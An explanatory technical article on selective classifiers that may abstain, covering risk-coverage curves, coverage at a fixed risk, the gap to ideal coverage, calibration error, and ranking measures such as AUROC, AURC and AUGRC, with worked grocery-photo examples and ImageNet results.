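# Overconfident neural classifiers and the gap between achieved and ideal coverage at a fixed risk

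## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers answer every time, including on inputs where they are likely to be wrong. A selective classifier can also abstain, in which case the input goes to a person or a slower system, or gets no answer. Abstaining on the doubtful cases lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but neural networks have often had to abstain far more than their accuracy would suggest. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues tested several networks that answer questions about images. The best were right more than 70% of the time. When the researchers allowed at most 1% of the answers given to be wrong, the same networks could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. They would therefore have been right on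 most of the questions they left unanswered.

### From an input to a confidence score

A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A larger logit favours its class, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class j is

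pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network that sorts photographs of groceries into soup, cereal and detergent produces the logits 4, 2 and 1 for one photograph. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the softmax values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest value, here soup. That value, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which some papers call MaxProb or softmax response. It is the usual confidence score, the number used to rank a system's answers from most to least trusted.

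A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that 84% of the answers with a score of 0.84 are right. The softmax formula does not guarantee this, even though its values look like probabilities. A classifier that abstains does not need calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the score only has to rank the answers well, and that its absolute values are irrelevant. Any other number computed from the input could replace the maximum softmax probability (MSP) if it ranked the answers better.

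### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

To make a classifier selective, its operator picks a threshold θ. The system answers when the confidence score is at least θ and abstains otherwise. Write g(x) = 1 if the system answers input x and g(x) = 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On n labelled inputs,

coverage = (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)) / n

risk = (ℓ₁g(x₁) + … + ℓₙg(xₙ)) / (g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)).

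Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. When an answer can be partly right, the loss ℓ can fall between 0 and 1. For example, Whitehead and colleagues compare each answer with ten human answers, and give full credit for at least four matches and partial credit for one to three.

Suppose the grocery classifier has labelled ten photographs, seven of them correctly. The table lists its answers from highest to lowest score. Each row gives the coverage and risk when the threshold equals that row's score.

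| Threshold | Answer with this score | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33.3% |
| 0.91 | right | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25.0% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| 0.82 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 70% | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| 0.66 | right | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25.0% |
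| 0.58 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30.0% |

Plotting the risk column against the coverage column gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve shows every combination of risk and coverage the operator can get from this classifier and score by moving the threshold.

Over thousands of answers, a stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but it can also raise it. Whitehead and colleagues describe the trade-off as if a stricter threshold always lowered the risk. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.58 to 0.74 discards two correct answers, and the risk goes up from 22.2% to 28.6%. The highest risk, 33.3%, comes at a threshold of 0.95, so a system that answered only those three photographs would do worse than one that answered all ten. Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scored answers, and the risk drops only if the error rate among them is higher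 than the risk before the change. The risk never rises if lower-scored answers are always wrong at least as often as higher-scored ones, but the wrong answer at 0.95 breaks that pattern here.

Because the curve can go up and down, a given level of risk may be within reach at several separate coverages. Coverage at risk r, written C@r, is the largest of them:

C@r = the maximum of coverage(θ) over all thresholds θ with risk(θ) ≤ r.

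For r = 20%, the thresholds 0.99, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.82 all qualify, and the largest coverage among them is 60%. C@25% is 90%. C@1% is only 20%, because a single error puts the risk above 1% unless there are at least 99 correct answers. If the three errors had ranked last in confidence, the same classifier could have answered seven of the ten photographs with no errors. In general, a classifier with accuracy a could ideally answer a fraction a/(1 − r) of its inputs, up to a maximum of 1.

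### From character readers to deep networks

Letting a classifier abstain is a much older idea than deep learning. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) considered machines that read printed characters, where worn print and noise in the device could make one letter look like another. It treated each reading as a decision whose possible outcomes have losses. In the simplest version, given by Highleyman (1962), an error has loss c, abstaining has a smaller loss c₀, and a correct reading has no loss. If the most probable character has probability p given the scan, answering has an expected loss of c(1 − p). The machine should therefore answer when p is greater than 1 − c₀/c. For example, if c is 1 and c₀ is 0.1, it should answer when p exceeds 0.9.

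*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) added a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, so the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone. This works because Chow assumes the probabilities are the true ones. Characters whose most likely reading has probability 0.95 are misread one time in twenty, so the error rate can be calculated by counting the characters at each level of probability.

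A neural network only estimates these probabilities. The abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote sensing images, states that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off. For example, under the rule and with the costs above, the classifier answers the four of the ten photographs that score over 0.9. It gets one wrong and abstains on the other six, for a total cost of 1.6. Abstaining on all ten would have cost 1.0, and answering only the two with the highest scores would have cost 0.8.

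El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, shifted attention from costs to the trade-off between risk and coverage. They adopted the term selective classification and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They mainly study the extreme case in which some rule in the learner's repertoire labels every input correctly and the learner must guarantee zero risk. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where those rules agree. The correct rule is always kept, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. If the repertoire is finite, the share of inputs rejected shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If it is infinite, this limit on rejection can disappear. For linear classifiers, they construct a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees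 zero risk must reject everything.

"On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification" (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) concludes that very small risks may in general require very high rejection rates. This is a worst-case result, and the paper also proves that linear classifiers can keep substantial coverage at zero risk when the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The worst-case result limits the coverage that can be guaranteed without knowing the data distribution, but it doesn't predict the coverage of any particular network.

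Earlier work on neural networks with a reject option had followed Chow and set costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv objected that in many applications nobody can name sensible ones, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They took trained deep networks as they were, used the MSP as the score, and let the user name a target risk. An algorithm then chose the threshold on labelled data held out from training, so that the true risk would stay under the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 93.5% accuracy answered 79% of the test images at a target of 1%. ImageNet, with a thousand classes, was harder:

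| Target risk | Share of ImageNet test images answered (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 25% | 96% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv regarded these selective classifiers as extremely effective. That is fair in comparison with answering everything, since fewer than one answer in ten was wrong at 65% coverage. In the bottom row, the network answered 96% of images and got about a quarter of those wrong, so it was right on roughly three quarters of all images. If it could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it could answer at least that many at a risk of 2%, but it answered only about one quarter.

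### Fixing the risk or fixing the coverage

An operator can put the problem in two ways, which Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, set side by side:

- Fix the risk and maximise coverage: among all selective classifiers with risk at most r, find the one that answers most. The literature calls this the bounded-improvement model, and C@r is its score.
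- Fix the coverage and minimise risk: among all selective classifiers that answer at least a share c of the inputs, find the one with the fewest errors per answer. This is the bounded-abstention model, and Chow's 1957 paper already contains a version of it, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

On the ten photographs, a risk limit of 20% gives a threshold of 0.82 and a coverage of 60%. A coverage floor of 70% gives a threshold of 0.58, at which the system answers nine photographs with a risk of 22.2%. Answering exactly seven would raise the risk to 28.6%. In practice, most methods that use a coverage floor do stop at the floor. They sort the scores of a held-out sample and set the threshold at the matching percentile. This doesn't require labels, but checking a risk limit does.

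Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, when the true probabilities are known, both forms of the problem and Chow's cost-based form lead to the same strategy. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest expected loss, ranks the inputs by their probability of error, and accepts them up to a cutoff. This is plausible because swapping a group of accepted inputs for an equally large group of rejected inputs with a lower probability of error would reduce the risk without changing the coverage. Only the position of the cutoff depends on the form of the problem. When the risk is fixed, the cutoff generally lies above the target risk, because the target limits the average probability of error over all accepted inputs. A system held to 1% can accept an input with a 3% chance of error if enough safer inputs offset it.

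Which form to use usually depends on the circumstances. A bank that sends doubtful loan applications to its staff, an example from Pugnana and colleagues, may have enough staff to review only a limited number, and this limit fixes the coverage. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes the general case, in which nobody can quantify the loss from an abstention exactly, but rejected cases can be processed only so fast.

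A fixed, low risk makes more sense when the person who receives an answer has no good way to check it. Blind and low-vision people who photograph a package and ask a model what is in it are often in this position. Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people for *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), and 77% used AI tools to identify products at least once a week. They also ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model was accurate on 98% of the photographs without quality problems, but on only 75% of those with blur, rotation or bad framing. In an earlier study that they cite, blind participants noticed only half of a recogniser's errors, even with repeated attempts. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a similar finding, that participants who believed a recogniser was right were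 almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. For medication labels and medical reports, the blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to ask a sighted person or to compare several AI tools. If a model abstains, the user has to take another photograph or ask for help, but a confident misreading of a medicine label may go unnoticed until someone has taken the wrong pill.

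## Ideal coverage, and why a few confident errors put it out of reach

Ideal coverage is the coverage a classifier would reach at a permitted risk r if its confidence score ranked every correct answer above every error. It depends only on r and the classifier's accuracy a.

Take a classifier that labels 1,000 inputs and gets 800 of them right. With a perfect ranking, the operator can lower the threshold until the system gives all 800 correct answers, and the risk is still zero. A limit of 1% leaves room for a few errors as well. Eight errors among 808 answers make a risk of 0.99%, and a ninth would push it to 1.11%, so the ideal coverage is 80.8%. In general, if the system adds wrong answers on a share w of the inputs, the risk is w/(a + w). This reaches r when w = ar/(1 − r), and adding w to a gives

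ideal coverage = a/(1 − r), up to a maximum of 1.

No ranking can beat this figure. A system that answers a share c of its inputs at risk r gives correct answers on a share (1 − r)c, which cannot exceed a.

When the permitted risk is low, ideal coverage is only slightly higher than accuracy. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, it is 84.2% at a risk of 5%, 88.9% at 10% and 100% at 20%.

The coverage gap is ideal coverage minus the coverage a system achieves at the same risk. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give an example from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Their network was about 71% accurate. When it answered the half of the images with the highest MSP, its risk was about 6%. Ideal coverage at that risk is 0.71/0.94, or 75.5%, so the coverage gap was about 25 percentage points. Rabanser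 and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, instead fix the coverage and measure how far the accuracy of the answers falls short of what a perfect ranking would achieve. They call this the selective classification gap.

### What the best possible score could attain

Building a perfect ranking requires knowing the labels. A confidence score is computed from the input alone, and the input does not always determine the label. Suppose a photograph shows the back of a plain white box, and half of such boxes hold cereal and half hold detergent. The answer "cereal" is right half of the time, but the photographs look the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

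Attainable coverage is the largest coverage at risk r that the best score computable from the input can reach. It is often lower than ideal coverage. Suppose a classifier always answers 70% of its inputs correctly, gets another 20% right with probability one half, and always gets the remaining 10% wrong. Its accuracy is again 80%, and its ideal coverage at 1% risk is again 80.8%. On 1,000 inputs, the best score ranks the 700 that are always answered correctly first. The classifier can answer all of these and only about 14 of the 200 it gets right half the time, because those 14 add about 7 errors, which is about 1% of the 714 answers. Attainable coverage is therefore 71.4%, and no better score can close the 9.4-point gap to ideal coverage.

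The best score ranks inputs by their true probability of being answered correctly, the order that Franc and colleagues proved optimal. Let e(x) be the probability that the answer to input x is wrong. The expected risk is at most r exactly when the sum of e(x) − r over all accepted inputs is zero or less. Accepting inputs with e(x) below r lowers this sum, which lets the system accept some inputs with e(x) above r. Every accepted input counts the same towards coverage, so the system should accept all inputs with e(x) below r, then add the rest in increasing order of e(x) until the next one would push the sum above zero.

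In the example, each of the 700 certain inputs adds 0.01 to the budget, for a total of 7. Each coin-flip input uses 0.49, so the budget allows 14.3 of them. The ideal coverage comes from the same calculation, using actual outcomes instead of probabilities. The 800 correct answers add 8 and each error uses 0.99, so the budget allows 8 errors.

The proof by Franc and colleagues holds for any given classifier, including one that often picks the wrong class. It also covers ties, where inputs have the same probability of error. The 200 coin-flip inputs are tied, so a plain threshold accepts either all of them, which gives a risk of 11.1%, or none, which gives a coverage of 70%. The optimal rule accepts each one with a fixed probability, which is 1/14 in this example.

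In practice nobody knows e(x). Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that the MSP would produce the optimal ranking if a network's softmax values were the true class probabilities.

Attainable coverage can be far below the ideal even for a perfectly well-informed score. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, describe a problem with two classes in which the input is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability x. The best classifier predicts 1 when x is above one half and has an accuracy of 75%. Its surest answers are those near the two ends. If it answers only when x lies within a distance s of either end, its coverage is 2s and its risk is s/2, so its coverage at risk r is 4r. At 1% it can answer 4% of inputs, although the ideal is 75.8%. (Gangrade, Kag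 and Saligrama themselves limit errors as a share of all inputs, which allows a coverage of 20% at a limit of 1%. One in twenty of the answers given is then wrong.)

### Errors that score like correct answers

A coverage gap can also arise when the inputs determine the correct answer but the score ranks even a few errors too high. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. Suppose a share q of the errors are confident errors, with scores distributed exactly like those of the correct answers, and all other errors score below every correct answer.

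As the operator raises the threshold, the ordinary errors go first. After that only correct answers and confident errors remain, and a higher threshold removes the same proportion of each. At half of the correct answers, for instance, the system gives 400 correct answers and 100q wrong ones in expectation. The proportion cancels, and the risk stays at

200q/(800 + 200q),

however high the threshold. For a classifier with accuracy a, this lowest reachable risk is (1 − a)q/(a + (1 − a)q).

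If q is 4%, there are 8 confident errors. The system can give these along with all 800 correct answers at a risk of 0.99%, so its coverage at 1% risk is 80.8%, the same as the ideal. If q is 5%, there are 10 confident errors and the lowest reachable risk is 1.23%. The two extra errors among 1,000 answers reduce coverage at 1% risk to zero, and abstaining more often cannot raise it.

Coverage at 1% risk is zero for the underlying distribution. In a test on 1,000 inputs, a run of about 73 correct answers would come before the first confident error on average, so measured coverage at 1% risk would average at least 7% through luck alone. On 100,000 inputs, this run would be about as long but would make up less than 0.1% of the test.

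The usual measure of ranking quality, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), barely changes when coverage collapses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outranks a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as half. In this model it is 1 − q/2, since an ordinary error always loses the comparison and a confident error wins half of the time. It falls from 98% to 97.5% while coverage at 1% risk falls from 80.8% to zero. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, recommends both AUROC and coverage at a required accuracy for comparing networks that differ in accuracy. An operator with a strict risk limit has to rely on coverage, because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, and most of those pairs don't involve the few errors ranked at the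 top.

Confident errors can also tie with the most confident correct answers. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), confidence methods often give several inputs the same score, especially at 0 and 1. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP rounds to 1 once the logits differ by about 17. No threshold can separate answers that share the top score, so the error rate among them is the risk at the strictest threshold that accepts any answers. An evaluation program that orders tied answers arbitrarily can report a low risk at a small coverage that no threshold could produce.

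### Smoother score distributions

The sudden drop between 4% and 5% comes from the simplified model, in which confident errors stay equally common all the way to the top. Real scores usually change more gradually. Write C(θ) for the share of correct answers that score at least θ, and E(θ) for the share of errors that do. The risk is at most r when

E(θ)/C(θ) ≤ ar/((1 − a)(1 − r)).

For an accuracy of 80% and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 4.04%, so an error must be about 25 times less likely than a correct answer to pass the threshold. In the simplified model, the ratio on the left cannot fall below q, so coverage is zero whenever q exceeds 4.04%.

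Now suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of the same width, with the correct answers centred higher. The ratio then keeps falling as the threshold rises, and the operator can reach any risk above zero by giving up enough coverage. The table compares this model with the simplified one. In each row, the distance between the two means gives this model the same AUROC as the simplified one.

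| Share of errors that are confident (q) | Lowest reachable risk, simplified model | AUROC, both models | Coverage at 1% risk, simplified model | Coverage at 1% risk, bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50% | 99% | 80.8% | 76% |
| 4% | 0.99% | 98% | 80.8% | 70% |
| 5% | 1.23% | 97.5% | 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.44% | 95% | 0% | 53% |
| 20% | 4.76% | 90% | 0% | 29% |

With bell curves, coverage doesn't drop suddenly, but it is still far below the ideal. Even at an AUROC of 90%, the system answers 29% of inputs when the ideal is 80.8%. The simplified model does better in the first two rows because its ordinary errors all have lower confidence than the correct answers, while with bell curves some errors score as high as the less confident correct answers.

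*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) gives conditions under which a stricter threshold helps. It defines the margin of an answer as the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the distribution of margins is symmetric and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. Then, as the threshold rises, the accuracy of the answers given never falls if the classifier is right on at least half of all inputs, and never rises if it is right on fewer than half.

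Accuracy that never falls as the threshold rises may still stop improving early. A double exponential distribution, which has two exponential tails back to back, also meets the condition. If a classifier with 80% accuracy has margins with this distribution, raising the threshold lowers its risk from 20% to 13.8% and no further. Whether a system can reach 1% risk depends on how quickly errors become rare relative to correct answers at the highest scores, which accuracy alone does not determine. Cattelan and Silva report an ImageNet classifier whose risk did not fall below 5% at any coverage until they replaced its confidence score.

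A curve computed over all inputs can also hide confident errors concentrated in one group. Jones and colleagues tested networks on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the threshold became stricter, but the groups on which the networks did worst had disproportionately many confident errors. In CelebA, where the network had to recognise hair colour in portraits, accuracy on the worst group fell as the threshold rose. In three other datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In one of these, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients not yet treated. A hospital that checked only the overall risk would not notice that abstention was not preventing these errors.

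### Partial credit lowers the ideal

The formula a/(1 − r) assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Under the partial-credit rule that Whitehead and colleagues use for visual question answering, an answer earns 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 for one, two or three matches with the human answers. A model's accuracy is its average credit.

Their most accurate model had an accuracy of 70.01%. The formula gives it an ideal coverage of 70.7% at 1% risk, but the true figure is 65.71%. The formula assumes that the missing 30% of credit comes entirely from wrong answers, which a perfect ranking could leave out. Some of it comes from partly right answers, and including these adds to the risk as well as the credit. If every answer earned a credit of 0.7, for example, the model's accuracy would be 70%, but its risk would be 30% at every coverage, so its ideal coverage at 1% risk would be zero.

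To find the ideal with partial credit, rank the answers by the credit they earn and go down the list until the average loss reaches r. At a limit of 1%, even an answer with a credit of 0.9 needs nine fully correct answers to offset it. An answer with a credit of 0.6 needs 39, and one with 0.3 needs 69. At higher limits, partial credit matters less and eventually stops mattering:

| Permitted risk | a/(1 − r) for an accuracy of 70.01% | Ideal coverage with partial credit |
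|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The two columns agree once the risk limit is at least 9.86%. This is the risk when the system gives every answer that earns some credit, 77.67% of the total, and no others. To increase coverage further, it can add only wholly wrong answers, as in the original derivation.

The correction narrows the coverage gap only slightly. With the MSP as its score, the model answered 6.83% of the questions at 1% risk, so the gap was 58.9 points, compared with 63.9 under the simple formula.

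### Is hindsight a fair standard?

It seems unfair to judge a confidence score against a ranking that nobody could produce without the labels. The coin-flip example supports this objection, and the example from Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama supports it more strongly, because even the best possible score has a coverage gap of almost 72 points there. Rabanser and Papernot state that their ideal assumes no label noise. Whitehead and colleagues concede that reaching the best possible coverage "may not be realistic". Geifman and colleagues define an optimal score as one that orders inputs by their probability of error, but in the same paper they measure actual scores against the ranking that is optimal in hindsight.

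Attainable coverage would be a fairer standard, but computing it requires the true probability of error for every input. Researchers can specify these probabilities for a problem they invent. For photographs and questions they would have to estimate them, and the estimates could be wrong in the same way as the scores under test. Computing ideal coverage requires only the labels already in the test set. Ideal coverage is also an upper limit, so a small gap proves that a score is close to the best possible, but a large gap could come from either the score or the inputs.

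If two scores rank the answers of the same classifier on the same test set, they have the same ideal coverage, so the difference between their gaps is the difference in the coverage they achieve. Any part of the gap that no score could close cancels out. It does not cancel between datasets, so a perfect score on ambiguous data can have a larger gap than a poor score on clean data. The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a score unless something is known about the noise.

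In visual question answering, some direct evidence suggests that faulty labels are unlikely to account for most confident errors. Whitehead and colleagues set a heavy penalty for errors, which kept the risk near 1%, and then inspected by hand the answers that had earned no credit. About 93% of these were correctly marked wrong. In the rest, the human answers were incomplete, for example, or used different words for the same thing. This check covers only the answers the models gave, so it cannot establish the attainable coverage for the whole dataset. But when a person can see from the picture that an answer is wrong, the input contains the information needed to rank it low, and a better confidence score could in principle use it.

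## Overconfidence, calibration and ranking

Most research on neural network confidence has measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, but coverage at a fixed risk depends only on ranking. A network can be good at one and bad at the other, so overconfidence does not by itself explain a coverage gap.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct, and underconfident if it is lower. The classifier gave the ten grocery photographs an average score of 0.791 and labelled seven of them correctly, so it is overconfident by about nine percentage points.

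An overall average can hide mistakes that cancel out, such as too much confidence in some answers and too little in others. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), avoids some of this by sorting the answers into bins by score. If n_b of the n answers fall into bin b, with average score conf_b and share correct acc_b, then

ECE = the sum over all bins of (n_b/n) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

With bins of width 0.2, the ten photographs give:

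| Scores in the bin | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 0.920 | 0.833 | 0.087 | 0.052 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.093. Halving the bin width would raise it to 0.303 for the same answers, because most bins would then hold a single photograph, where the share correct can only be 0 or 1. A large test set reduces this noise, but ECE figures from studies that use different bins are still hard to compare.

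The ECE also doesn't depend on the order of answers within a bin. Suppose the wrong answer at 0.95 and the right answer at 0.82 swapped scores. Both are in the top bin, so the ECE would stay at 0.093. But the five highest-scored answers would all be right, and coverage at 1% risk would rise from 20% to 50%. Studies of real networks often use 15 bins. If these have equal width, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. When most of a network's correct answers score in this range, every threshold that matters at 1% risk may fall inside that bin.

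### Calibration without ranking, and the reverse

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv illustrate the difference with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time but gives a score of 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one.

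Model A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its score is useless for abstaining because every prediction gets the same score. Model B's predictions scored 0.6 are always right and those scored 0.4 are always wrong, so every score is off by 0.4 and the ECE is 0.4. Yet an investor who acts only on predictions scored 0.6 never makes a mistake.

Galil and colleagues correctly treat Model B as better at assessing its own predictions, but which model is more useful depends on the permitted risk. Model B can answer 40% of inputs at a risk limit of either 5% or 1%, while Model A can answer all of them at 5% and none at 1%.

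Model B's calibration is also easy to repair. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 reduces the ECE to zero without changing the order of the predictions, so the coverage stays the same. No such replacement can help Model A, because its score contains no information about which predictions are wrong.

An operator who has no labelled data must estimate risk from the scores, and poor calibration makes that estimate unreliable. If scores are calibrated at every level, the expected risk above a threshold is one minus the average score of the accepted answers. At a threshold of 0.88, the grocery classifier accepts five photographs with an average score of 0.94, which gives an estimated risk of 6%, but the actual risk is 20%. An operator with labelled examples can measure the risk directly instead of relying on the scores.

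### What the summary measures leave out

A risk-coverage curve contains everything an operator needs, but hundreds of curves are hard to compare, so researchers usually reduce each one to a single number. One such number, AUROC, does not measure accuracy, so a classifier that is right 40% of the time, like Model B, can have an AUROC of 100%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) takes accuracy into account. It is the average risk over all coverages from 0 to 1:

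AURC = ∫₀¹ risk(c) dc.

A lower AURC is better. Model A has an AURC of 0.05, since its risk is 5% at every coverage. Model B's risk is zero up to a coverage of 40% and then climbs to 60%, which gives an AURC of about 0.23. The paper prints 0.12, but its own method gives 0.23, and Model A has the lower AURC either way. AURC therefore doesn't show that Model B can answer 40% of inputs without error.

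Geifman and colleagues introduced excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same answers, to remove the effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues show that it does so only partly. They compare two classifiers that each give all their answers the same score and so cannot rank them. The excess AURC is about 0.32 for the classifier with 20% accuracy and about 0.18 for the one with 80% accuracy. Cattelan and Silva divided the excess by its value for a random score, so that 0 always means a perfect ranking and 1 means a random one.

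*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection to AURC, which is that a few errors near the top of the ranking can dominate the average because risk there is calculated over few answers. In a test of 1,000 answers, an error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th. AURC can even improve when accuracy and AUROC both get worse.

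Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It averages the errors among the answers given as a share of all inputs, the same quantity that Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama limit. An error ranked first then adds only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The second term is what remains under a perfect ranking. The first grows with the share of pairs in which a wrong answer outranks a right one. Put another way, AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn answers are either both wrong or one right and one wrong in the wrong order. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" when they describe it in words.)

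For a single classifier, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC ranks confidence scores exactly as AUROC does and is just as insensitive to a few errors among the most confident predictions. The table shows all four measures for the simplified model from the previous section, in which accuracy is 80% and a share q of the errors have scores distributed like those of the correct answers.

| Measure | Perfect ranking | q = 4% | q = 5% | Random score |
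|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 100% | 98% | 97.5% | 50% |
| AURC | 0.0215 | 0.0294 | 0.0314 | 0.2000 |
| Excess AURC | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 | 0.1785 |
| AUGRC | 0.0200 | 0.0232 | 0.0240 | 0.1000 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage collapses between the two middle columns, but the other three measures change almost as little as AUROC does. AURC and excess AURC change somewhat more than AUGRC because they give more weight to highly ranked errors.

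Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one score had a worse AURC than another, even though it had a better AUROC and its classifier was more accurate. Four errors out of 446 produced the first four peaks in the first score's risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The highest-ranked errors were often on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

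This is a good reason not to let a handful of bad labels decide which method is better. But if the labels are right, an operator with a strict risk limit most needs to know about those four errors. Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods in general, and the ordinary risk at a chosen threshold for judging a particular application. A good AUGRC therefore shouldn't be read as evidence of high coverage at 1% risk.

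### The study of 523 ImageNet classifiers

Galil and colleagues evaluated 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. They used the MSP as the score and measured accuracy, AUROC, AURC, ECE and the coverage available at a required accuracy. AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. It had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), so more accurate networks did not generally give better rankings.

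The highest coverage at a strict risk limit came from a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to the others. It could answer 47% of the images at 1% risk (99% accuracy) and 80% at 5% risk (95% accuracy). Only ViTs exceeded 30% coverage at 1% risk. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either level of accuracy at any coverage.

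The paper does not identify the ViT, but its figures set a lower bound on the coverage gap. A network that is right on 95% of its answers at 80% coverage is right on at least 76% of all images, so its ideal coverage at 1% risk is at least 76.8%. Its gap was therefore at least 29.8 points. The most likely candidate is ViT-L/16-384, which had the highest AUROC in the study. Cattelan and Silva measured its accuracy at 87.1% and that of EfficientNet-V2-XL at 85.6%. From these accuracies, the ideal coverages are:

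| Classifier | Ideal coverage at 1% risk | Ideal coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 86.4% | 90.1% |

If ViT-L/16-384 is the network that reached 47% coverage at 1% risk and 80% at 5%, its gaps were about 41 and 12 points. EfficientNet-V2-XL achieved no coverage at either limit, so its gap was the entire ideal coverage. The two networks differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy, so almost all of the difference in their coverage comes from how they rank their answers.

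EfficientNet-V2-XL is the classifier mentioned earlier whose risk never fell below 5% until Cattelan and Silva replaced its score. They plotted its curve next to those of two ViTs, and at a limit of 2% the comparison looks like this:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AURC | AUGRC | Coverage at 2% risk | Ideal coverage | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.026 | 0.021 | 61.9% | 88.9% | 27.0 |
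| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3 |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | 73.7% | 0.076 | at least 0.057 | 36.2% | 75.2% | 39.0 |

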